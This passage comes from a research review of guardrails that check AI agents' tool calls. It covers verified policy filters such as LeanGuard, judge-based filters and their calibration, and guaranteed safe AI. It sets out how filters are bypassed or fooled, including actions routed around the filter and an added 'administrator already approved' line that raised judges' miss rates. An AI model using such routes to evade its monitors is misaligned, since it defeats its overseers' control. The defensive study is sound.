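Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, remove the language model from the path between the call and the checker. LeanGuard takes the arguments directly from the tool call and the other facts from the application's database and a log of earlier events. Its policies are programs in Lean, and it allows a call only if:

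- at least one rule permits the action
- every requirement that applies is met
- no rule forbids it
- the checker evaluates all the rules without an error.

The last condition prevents missing data from authorising an action. Suppose a rule requires that an order is not cancelled, and the order's status is missing. A checker might treat "the order is cancelled" as false and allow the call. LeanGuard instead treats the missing status as an error and denies the call.

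The policies can also refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to read an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues gave the policy language a separate mathematical definition and proved that the checker matches it for every policy and every history. Lean checks the proofs once, when the developer builds the policy, so checking a call doesn't require a new proof.

The guarantees assume that the code that reads the database and the process that turns a conversation into a record of consent both work correctly. LeanGuard ties each approval to one exact action and lets the agent use that approval only once. If a user approves an email to one person, the agent cannot use that approval to email somebody else or to send a second copy. In the experiments, though, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

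Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Without a guardrail, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, they executed none. The researchers acknowledge that this result is guaranteed by design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls it has approved.

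The paper also compares LeanGuard with Progent, which limits tool calls through symbolic rules about an agent's privileges, and ToolSafe, which uses a trained model to check each call. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.6% of runs with Progent and 1.6% with ToolSafe, compared with 2.0% without a guardrail. These differences may be due to chance. The comparison favours LeanGuard because it counts violations of LeanGuard's own policy.

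### What a denial does to the task

Denying a tool call prevents one action, but the user still wants the task done. The agent may then repeat the same call, give up, or pursue the goal in another way that also breaks the rules.

Explaining why a call was blocked can help the agent complete its task. In the τ²-bench tests, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guardrail and 68.9% when LeanGuard only reported that a call had not run. They completed 70.9% when the message also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm". The remaining difference from the unguarded agents is small enough to be due to chance, although success fell by 7.9 percentage points in retail tasks and rose slightly in airline and telecom tasks.

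LeanGuard also has a search that repairs denied calls. For example, if an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70, the search may lower the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. It returns a repair only with a proof that the policy accepts the new call. Of the 1,613 calls that broke the policy, 252 failed because of their arguments, and the search repaired 88 of these, taking a median of 2 milliseconds per denial. Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded denials after the experiments, so the agents never received the repairs.

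Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a violation, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Ask the agent for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Ask for a new plan and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

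Most of the gain in completed tasks comes from asking the agent for a new plan, but the agent can ignore that request unless its tool call is also blocked.

The policy itself can have a much larger effect. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues used a policy that let agents read the customer's records but not change anything. The success rate of attacks through direct instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Half of the lost tasks were medical ones in which LeanGuard blocked the agent from registering the patient, and most of the others needed another change that the policy did not authorise. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need to change anything, task completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

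### The verifier tax

The August 2026 survey by Dantas and colleagues uses the term "verifier tax" for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. It reports that a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The survey gives this finding its lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single, unreplicated study.

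Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report that study in *The Verifier Tax*. They use the term differently, to mean the extra conversation and computation that a verifier requires. They tested two fairly small models on τ-bench, with and without a verifier that had access to the policy. A task counts as a safe success if the agent completes it without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Safe success without verifier | Safe success with verifier |
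|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rate. Adding it changed overall success by at most 3.4 percentage points, and in three of the four cases success rose slightly. The 94% figure comes from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the retail tasks. Even there, nearly every task the agent completed included a violation that the verifier did not block.

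The verifier was also the same language model as the agent, prompted to check each action, rather than a verified filter. After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier, so it explains little of the result, but a system with this rule cannot guarantee anything.

Agents with the verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without it. Some of this increase came from a separate planning step that Sah and colleagues added along with the verifier.

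Other tests show that enforcement can increase task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small Python checks on tool arguments and database records, and both safety and task success improved. A forbidden call can change a record in a way that makes the task impossible to finish, and blocking the call prevents this. These results suggest that the effect of enforcement on task success depends on whether the policy permits the actions the task needs and whether the agent can find an acceptable way to continue after a blocked call.

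### Actions that bypass the filter

These guarantees hold only if every action passes through the filter. If the agent can also reach the email server through a web browser, a rule on `send_email` doesn't prevent it from sending emails.

A tool that runs arbitrary commands is a problem even if every call passes through the filter, because a single command can send an email, delete a file or change the policy. LeanGuard refuses a call if it cannot determine what the call would do. In the DTap tests, it refused 2,728 general shell commands for this reason, including harmless ones. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover policies that authorise actions that could compromise the monitor.

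The agent's replies to the user can also do harm without any tool call. In the DTap tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, though it approved no data-changing calls in those attacks. The harm was in the text, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, and checking for it requires judging what the text means.

### Records, arguments and translated rules

The filter's records must also match the tools' actual data. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes this data while Agent-C is running. That assumption fails if, for example, an employee changes an order after Agent-C has checked it but before the agent's call takes effect.

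A similar problem arises when a tool doesn't respond. If an email server times out, the email may still have gone out, and a filter that records only successful calls would let the agent send it again. LeanGuard therefore records each approved call before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps the record and doesn't retry the call automatically.

An argument can have the right type and still break an assumption behind the policy. For example, team@example.com may be a company address that forwards its messages to outsiders. Sah and colleagues found that most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail tasks involved customer or order identifiers that the model had invented. They propose using an ordinary program to reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. An identifier that passes this check could still belong to the wrong customer.

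Finally, someone has to translate the written policy correctly. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and utility with these rules as with the handwritten ones. This is encouraging, but the two sets of rules differed, and equal scores on one set of ordinary tasks do not show that they would agree on every call.

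A language model drafted LeanGuard's policies for τ²-bench and people corrected them, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. The rules cover only the parts of the written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, and two of them are stricter than the original. A language model that judged the finished runs against the written policy flagged 88 of 1,349, although LeanGuard had approved every call in them. Sankar and colleagues examined these runs and found that some of the judge's complaints were wrong because it had not used facts available to LeanGuard. Other complaints correctly identified requirements missing from the Lean policy, including a limit on the total amount of extra mobile data a customer may add.

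## Safety properties about meaning and real-world effects

A filter can check only part of the rule "never send private data to a stranger" exactly. The recipient's address is an argument of the tool call, so the filter can look it up in a list of approved contacts. Whether the email contains private data is a semantic predicate, a yes-or-no question about meaning, and nobody knows an exact test for it. For example, a ban on long numbers would block invoice numbers as well as bank details, but let through "Sam's biopsy came back positive".

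### A proof that depends on a judge

The usual substitute for an exact test is a judge, a learned model that scores how likely the email is to break the rule. The filter blocks an email to a stranger if its score reaches a threshold.

A developer can still prove that this filter never lets an email scoring at or above the threshold go to an unapproved address. But the proof covers only the scores, and a private email may score below the threshold. This is why Ray offers only statistical guarantees for filters that rely on a judge.

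The filter can miss a private email and release it to a stranger, or it can falsely block a harmless email. Raising the threshold causes more misses and fewer false blocks.

### The frontier between misses and false blocks

Suppose a judge gives only three scores, and tests on many emails to strangers show how often each score occurs:

| Score | Share of private emails | Share of harmless emails |
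|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 15% | 25% |
| Low | 5% | 70% |

Blocking only emails with high scores misses 20% of private emails and stops 5% of harmless ones. Also blocking those with medium scores reduces misses to 5% but stops 30% of harmless emails. If the company will accept 10% misses, the filter can block every email with a high score and a random two thirds of those with medium scores, which stops 21.7% of harmless emails.

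No other rule based on these scores can do better. A high score is 16 times as common among private emails as among harmless ones, a medium score 0.6 times as common, and a low score 0.07 times. To block as few harmless emails as possible, a rule should block the scores with the highest ratio first and work down until the miss rate is acceptable. Any other rule with the same miss rate blocks some emails with a lower ratio in place of some with a higher one, and so blocks more harmless emails. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Ray uses it to define a frontier, which gives the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve with the same information at each permitted miss rate.

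The frontier also limits any software wrapped around the judge. If the wrapper's rules depend only on the judge's score, then however complicated they are, they only set how often to block emails with each score. Doing better than the frontier requires new information, such as a second judge's score or the conversation that led to the email.

One of Ray's experiments used 123 pairs of tool calls to show how much context can matter. Within each pair, the call and the surrounding text were identical, but the instruction to make the call came from the user in one version and from an untrusted tool result in the other. A judge that saw only the call would have to guess which version was unauthorised. Given the context, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108.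 The theorem guarantees that extra information cannot make the best possible rule worse, but a particular judge may fail to use that information.

### What happens after a block

The frontier depends on the assumption that the filter's decisions don't affect which emails the agent proposes next. But an agent may reword a blocked email and try again.

Ray proves that tests without a filter can miss this difference completely. For example, suppose two assistants each propose two emails. The first email is private 10% of the time, and if it goes out, the second is always harmless. The judge gives every email the same score, so it doesn't help. If the filter blocks the first email, one assistant's second email is harmless, while the other's is private half the time.

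A filter that must never let private data through has to block the first email in both cases. It can then let the first assistant continue, but it must block the second assistant again. On average, it stops 0.9 harmless emails per run with the first assistant and 1.4 with the second. Without a filter, the two assistants behave identically, so the company can't tell which one it has from recordings or judge scores of unfiltered runs, however many it collects.

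If the designer knows how the agent responds to blocks, software can calculate the best filter. In Ray's example, the agent's first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time, and 80% of those proposals break the rule. It gets a low score the other 60% of the time, and 20% of those break the rule. The run ends if the filter allows the first proposal; otherwise the agent makes a second one. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it breaks the rule 60% of the time after a blocked high score and 2% of the time after a blocked low one.

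A filter that stores the first score can therefore assess the second proposal better than the judge can. To keep violations to 5% of runs, this filter must stop an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run. A filter that uses only the current score and the step number must stop 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold must stop 1.14.

### Judges in a running agent

Ray also tested judges inside a running agent, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, on the AgentDojo benchmark of planted instructions. Each filter scored every proposed tool call and dropped those at or above its threshold:

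| Filter | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most of the agent's work. In one group of 560 runs, no attack succeeded even without a filter, yet this judge cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. Fewer attacks succeeded with the larger judge, but this may be due to chance. The two judges had different thresholds, so the results don't show which size is better.

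In a second experiment, Ray compared 389 runs with and without a filter. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the filter as proof that blocking led the agent into new violations. That is plausible, but some of these attacks may reflect ordinary variation, since 45 attacks succeeded against the unfiltered agent the first time and 38 the second, on the same tasks.

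Good scores on fixed examples did not guarantee good results in the running agent. On fixed examples, a third judge, Gemma-2-9B, scored the attacker's goal higher than the ordinary task in about 81% of comparisons. Ray then tried it in the running agent at three thresholds on two groups of tasks, and none significantly reduced attacks. On banking tasks, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

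### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold so that the miss rate has a proven limit. The developer collects n emails that break the rule, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To certify a miss rate of at most τ, the developer calculates

**k = (n + 1)τ, rounded down**

and sets the threshold to the k-th lowest score. The filter blocks every email that scores at least this much.

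Suppose the target is 0.1% and there are 999 examples. Then k is 1, and the threshold is the lowest score among the examples. If the next private email comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The filter misses it only if it scores lower than all the others, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 1,000. Even a useless judge would get the same certificate, but its filter would block nearly every harmless email.

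With 998 examples, k rounds down to 0. No score has that position, so the rule blocks everything. The miss rate is then zero, so the certificate holds, but it is useless. A useful certificate for a miss rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 examples of violations, which may be hard to find if violations are rare.

The 0.1% is also an average over all the sets of examples the developer might have collected. With exactly 999 examples and no tied scores, there is about a 14% chance that the filter's true miss rate is above 0.2%. The limit applies to one email, but an agent may send many. The simplest way to certify 0.1% for a whole run of 20 actions is to divide the target by 20, but this raises the minimum to 19,999 examples. Ray shows that calibrating on whole runs avoids the extra factor of 20, so 999 recorded runs would be enough if future runs resemble them.

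Ray applied the method to 23 judges, using 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. Each calibration used half of the 35 goals, which was too few to certify a miss rate of 5%, so all 23 filters blocked everything. With a target of 10%, the Gemma-2-9B filter missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. The tasks and goals were short instructions without context, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless on their own.

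A guardrail with a better judge can get the same certificate while blocking far fewer harmless calls. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, with a target of 10%, a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58% of harmless calls and a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 3%.

### Deliberate attacks

The ranking argument fails if violations during use differ from the examples. This can happen when the examples contain bank details but the agent starts handling medical records, or when an attacker finds wording that lowers a private email's score.

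Ray tested one such attack by adding a short text stating that an administrator had already approved the action to each of the 35 attackers' goals. With a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The miss rate fell for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although with so few examples this may be chance. A certificate based on ordinary examples would not protect against an attack this effective.

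In principle, a developer can allow for attacks by calibrating to a lower miss rate. If no attack can raise the miss rate for one action by more than 2 percentage points, calibrating to 3% keeps it at or below 5%. But the developer would need a proof that no wording raises the rate by more than 2 points. Testing attacks can't provide that proof, because it shows only that the largest possible increase is at least as large as the largest one found. The existing proofs about a classifier's final layer don't establish such a limit either.

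The exact part of the rule is unaffected, because no wording in the email changes the recipient's address. This is a reason to replace semantic predicates where possible with stricter exact ones that an attacker's wording can't affect, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file.

### From outputs to outcomes

Some rules are about what an output causes. Whether medical advice harms a patient depends on what the patient does with it and how their body responds, and neither is in the text.

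Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI in 2024 to handle such rules. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that a proposed output meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. A gatekeeper releases only outputs that come with such a proof or limit, and a simpler backup system takes over when an output has neither.

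The strength of the guarantee depends on the world model. Suppose a proof shows that a 1,000-step plan is safe according to the model, and the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. By the paper's formula, the probability that the plan is safe is at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. One remedy is to certify a short stretch of operation at a time and switch to a safe mode if the next certificate doesn't arrive.

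Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. For world models, they give the top grade to specifications, such as the cap on insulin doses, that hold in every possible world and so need no model. A trained simulator that nobody can interpret gets one of the lowest grades. For human behaviour, they suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of it.

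The specification may still need a judge, because one of the grades covers rules written in logic whose terms, such as "harm", are learned by neural networks. A proof about such a rule depends on those networks in the same way as the proof about private emails. The danger may be greater here, because a capable AI searching for plans that satisfy the rule may find plans that the network wrongly classifies as harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

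### A closed domain: balancing a power grid

Electricity generation has to match demand from moment to moment. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann says that using verified AI to balance the grid could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

All three components seem feasible for a grid. The specification could require that no line exceeds its capacity and that the grid's frequency stays within fixed limits for the next hour. The world model would contain the power flow equations, a range of possible demand, and a list of equipment that might fail. The verifier would have to show that the proposed settings meet the specification for every demand in the range and every failure on the list. Engineers can compare each assumption in the world model with measurements, and a monitor can detect when one no longer holds.

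Ammann writes that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable, and suggests learned certificates instead. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the desired operating point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system runs. If such a function exists, the grid must move towards the operating point. An AI can search for a suitable function by any method, and the verifier only has to check the result, though this check must cover every state in the region.

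### An open domain: biological harm

Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of a system that screens requests for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept beneficial ones. They describe the world model in a single line, as the relationship between molecular structures and disease.

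Nobody has a world model of this kind. A sequence can cause harm by encoding a virus or by changing a patient's own cells, and the outcome depends on the rest of the body and on what the buyer does with the DNA. The specification is even broader because the word "could" covers every use that anyone might find.

Supporters have suggested two ways to narrow the problem. One is a list of approved sequences, drawn up by a biosafety board. The synthesiser makes only what is on the list, so the check is exact and needs no knowledge of biology. The proof then shows that the synthesiser keeps to the list, and the board's judgement becomes part of the trusted base. Any new sequence has to wait for approval, which is a serious drawback for research.

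The other suggestion is to over-approximate the danger from viruses. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect it, so software could model how each protein a sequence encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence unless it can rule out entry. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells too. If the model of protein interactions were sound, the filter would stop every virus that enters cells through these surface proteins, but not toxins that act without entering cells. Supporters acknowledge that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

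### Objections and replies

Critics of guaranteed safe AI accept that proofs can remove bugs from software, but mostly doubt that the same methods can give strong guarantees about the physical world.

Critics point out that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers formally checked part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the check did not cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Supporters reply that a world model can be sound without being exact. For example, "demand will stay below 50 gigawatts" may be true even if nobody can predict the exact demand. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer for a power grid, where the assumptions can be tested. It is much less helpful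 for a persuasive message, because a model certain to cover everything readers might do would have to allow for any action at all, and a filter using that model would have to block almost every message.

The next objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a whole cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a cell that had been deliberately simplified, and a human body has trillions of more complicated cells. Supporters answer that a model can leave out most of the detail, and they concede that the approach doesn't suit chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans against people, the world must be predictable enough to model. But an attacker's ability to predict that one plan will work doesn't show that we can model every plan that might, which a guarantee requires.

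Critics also point out that a simulation needs accurate starting data. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Supporters reply that proving a limit, such as "the temperature stays below 50 degrees", doesn't require complete data. They are right if someone can find a limit that is true and tight enough to be useful, and the dispute is largely about how often this is possible.

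Both sides expect AI to help with proofs, but critics doubt that it will supply the models and specifications in time. The evidence on code so far fits this split between proofs and specifications, since Claude Opus 5.5's perfect score on competition programs relied on specifications that somebody else had supplied. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

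Another problem is showing that a proof applies to the machine actually being used. A DNA synthesiser might have a hidden fault or a backdoor, and a chatbot's users can't inspect the computer that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that erases its secret keys if it detects tampering. Ammann's plan lists the general problem as unsolved.

A critic who took part in the workshop where the proposal was drafted objects that supporters cite closed domains when arguing that it is feasible, but cite powerful general-purpose AI when arguing that it is necessary. This objection seems largely right. The 2024 paper presents guaranteed safe AI as a family of strategies for AI safety in general, but in later replies supporters defend a narrower claim, that many separate applications could protect software and infrastructure from dangerous AI systems and people. Those applications would be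 valuable, but they would not make a general-purpose AI safe to talk to.

The proof shows that the system is safe if the world model is right, and the run-time monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. The same critic argues that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but this overlooks the guarantee's condition. The objection does apply to the name "guaranteed safe", which suggests that there is no condition.

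Finally, the critic wanted to see a working demonstration. Supporters replied in early 2025 that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were already under way.

### ARIA's change of course

Many of those projects were part of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann, the programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

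ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, announced the first change. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper and then the programme's director, had cancelled a competition for teams that would develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper method. He said he did so because general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He wanted to expand the programme's software tools for writing models and checking proofs, and suggested a formally verified firewall as the leading demonstration. The firewall would protect internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control.

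By May 2026, Ammann had become the programme's director and published the revised plan, which moves £18 million from the cancelled work to the tools. The plan's second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims instead to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

Neither reason is an admission that the critics' technical objections are right. But the programme has moved its first demonstrations to software, where critics already agreed that proofs work. A firewall's specification covers which data may pass, so its world model can be far simpler than a model of biology or human behaviour.

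The programme plans to address power grids and other physical systems later, along with scientific models of epidemics, the climate and the economy. For the scientific models, Ammann writes that the programme may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic can still predict the wrong number of deaths.

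## What high dimension does to checking, repair and proof

Nobody can write an exact test for private data or biological harm. Even an exact rule can be hard to guarantee when the output is very large, such as a long text with thousands of tokens or an image with millions of numbers. How much the size matters depends on whether the guardrail has to check an output, repair it, or prove something about every possible output.

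Checking is often fast even for high-dimensional outputs. If the specification requires a million numbers to be in ascending order, a program can check this by comparing each number with the next, which takes 999,999 comparisons. Repairing the list by sorting it takes longer, but still only about 20 million comparisons.

Repair becomes hard when fixing one part of the output can break another. Suppose a network assigns 1,000 exams to 20 time slots, and no student may have two exams at once. A checker examines at most 499,500 pairs of exams. If two exams clash, the filter must move one of them, but every other slot may contain an exam that clashes with it, and moving that exam may cause further clashes. There are about 10¹³⁰¹ possible timetables, and deciding whether any is free of clashes is NP-complete. Size alone does not make repair hard, since projecting a million numbers onto one linear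 limit takes only a few passes.

Proof by listing every case quickly becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so no computer can test a filter on all of them. The proof for constrained decoding still covers them all because it works token by token, using a regular structure that people wrote into the parser. Nobody knows of a similar structure in most trained networks, so verifiers enclose the possible outputs in simple shapes and split the problem into cases. Both techniques work less well in higher dimensions.

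### Why enclosing shapes become loose

Suppose a network's possible outputs form a ball, and a verifier encloses them in the smallest cube that contains the ball. The cube is a sound over-approximation, but in high dimensions almost none of it is ball:

| Dimensions | Share of the cube that the ball fills |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |

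The rest of the volume lies towards the corners. If the ball has radius 1, every corner of the 20-dimensional cube is about 4.5 from the centre.

This matters only if the specification is sensitive to the corners. If it limits each number separately, the cube gives the same result as the ball, because the ball touches every face. But suppose the specification requires the 20 numbers to add up to at most 5. The largest sum in the ball is √20, or about 4.5, so the property holds. The largest sum in the cube is 20, so the verifier cannot prove the property. With a million numbers, the largest sums are 1,000 for the ball and 1,000,000 for the cube.

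The verifier can split the cube into smaller boxes and discard those that miss the ball. Halving the cube once in each direction gives about a million boxes in 20 dimensions and about 10³⁰ in 100. The same growth limits control methods that divide the state space into a grid.

### How errors add up

Statistical guarantees avoid listing cases, but small chances of failure compound as the number of steps grows. As in the world-model example, a plan of 1,000 independent steps, each with a 0.1% chance of failing, succeeds only about 37% of the time. Raising that to 99% requires cutting each step's chance of failing to about 1 in 100,000.

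Even when failures are not independent, as is often the case, the chance that at least one part fails is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). To guarantee with this bound that a million pixels are all correct with 99% probability, the average failure rate per pixel must be at most one in 100 million.

Sampling can rarely establish a rate that low. If n random samples all satisfy a property, a developer can claim with confidence 1 − δ that at least a share R of all cases satisfy it, where

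**n = ln δ / ln R**

Showing with 95% confidence that a single pixel's failure rate is at most one in 100 million takes about 300 million runs without a failure. Showing this for all million pixels at once takes about 1.7 billion, because the union bound also divides the allowed 5% chance of error among the pixels.

The formula does not contain the number of dimensions, which makes sampling attractive for modest targets. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling to map all the inputs for which a network's output has some property. Doing this exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic problem instead of finding one. In the paper's method, decision trees propose boxes of inputs, and a box is kept if n random points inside it all have the property. Claiming with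 99.9% confidence that 99% of a box qualifies takes 688 points, whether the box has five dimensions or 5,000. The remaining 1% could still contain the inputs that an attacker would choose.

### Exact proofs about labelled images

These problems combine in semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian, by giving each pixel a score for each class. An ACAS Xu network has only five output values, but a segmentation network has 180,224 for a small image of 128 by 128 pixels with 11 classes, according to *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for the NNV verifier.

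*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) was the first work on verifying the robustness of semantic segmentation networks. To save time, its method solves only a chosen share of the optimisation problems that would tighten the bounds, so the bounds are looser and the verifier proves less.

The early cases were small, as a later set of test problems shows. *Benchmark*, by Pal, Lee and Johnson, uses images of handwritten digits with at most 64 by 84 pixels. In its sample results, an attacker could darken up to five pixels of a 28-by-28 image by one brightness level out of 255. The verifier proved that, on average, more than 783 of the 784 pixel labels would stay the same.

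A percentage of this kind doesn't specify which labels may change. A CamVid street image has 691,200 pixels, so a guarantee for 99.9% of them leaves out 691, which might be enough to cover a distant pedestrian. Pal and colleagues therefore also measure the overlap between the original and altered regions for each class. In their 4-by-4 example image, two wrong labels reduce the share of unchanged pixels to 87.5% and the average overlap to 61.5%.

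Exact methods have also handled one industrial network. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, analysed a Boeing prototype that finds 16 points on a runway, such as its corners, to help an aircraft land. The network has about 2 million parameters, takes a grey image of 112 by 112 pixels, and outputs 250,880 numbers. The specification requires all 16 points to stay on exactly the same pixels when the image changes slightly. The verifier had three hours for each problem, and these are some of the results for 20 images:

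| Change to the image | Largest change | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same brightness change in every pixel | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Separate noise in every pixel | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate noise in every pixel | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The output size was the same throughout, so it does not explain the difference. A brightness change is a single number, while separate noise on each pixel has 12,544 dimensions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise the verifier could handle in every case is about 400,000 times smaller than one step of an ordinary 256-level camera. A proof for such small noise has little practical value, but the brightness proofs are useful because real lighting varies in roughly this way.

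Kouvaros and colleagues also allowed noise only near the key points. With noise of up to 0.01, the network was robust on every image when the altered neighbourhoods had size 2, and on none when they had size 64. The proofs cover the key points but do not bound the error in the aircraft's estimated position.

### Probabilistic bounds on millions of numbers

Exact tools still cannot verify larger segmentation networks. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tried two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NNV, on three networks with 5 to 15 million parameters. Both ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB of main memory and 48 GB of graphics memory.

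Their own method needs only to run the network many times. For each image, it works as follows:

1. It makes 4,000 randomly altered versions of the image and records the network's outputs.
2. It compresses each output to a much shorter list of numbers that keeps the directions in which the outputs vary most. It then forms the smallest convex set that contains these compressed outputs.
3. It makes another 8,000 altered versions. It replaces each output with the nearest point in the convex set, translated back to full size, and records the largest error in any of the output's numbers, relative to the usual error for that number.
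4. It sorts the 8,000 recorded errors and enlarges the convex set to allow for the second largest.

The resulting set contains the whole output for at least 99.9% of random alterations, with 99.7% confidence. About eight of the 8,000 samples should be among the 0.1% of alterations with the largest errors. The set can cover less than 99.9% of alterations only if at most one sample is among them, and the chance of that is about 0.3%.

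Each altered image contributes one error, the largest across all its pixels, so the method does not need the union bound and the number of pixels does not appear in the calculation. Conformal calibration uses the same ranking argument to set a judge's threshold.

| Images | Numbers in the output | Random alterations covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 262,144 | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
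| Eye scans | 92,416 | 99.9% | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 8,294,400 | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 2,490,368 | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

For Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues used a simpler version that encloses the outputs in a box and needs fewer samples. Taking minutes per image is acceptable for testing before deployment but far too slow for a filter in a moving car.

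The bounds still become looser in high dimension. The same group reported in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025) that traditional probabilistic methods become overly conservative as the output grows. To measure how loose the new method's bounds are, Hashemi and colleagues made a million further alterations of one CamVid image, changing about 6% of its pixels. The ranges they observed were on average 53% as wide as the certified ones. About three outputs in a million fell outside the certified ranges, while the guarantee allows 1,000.

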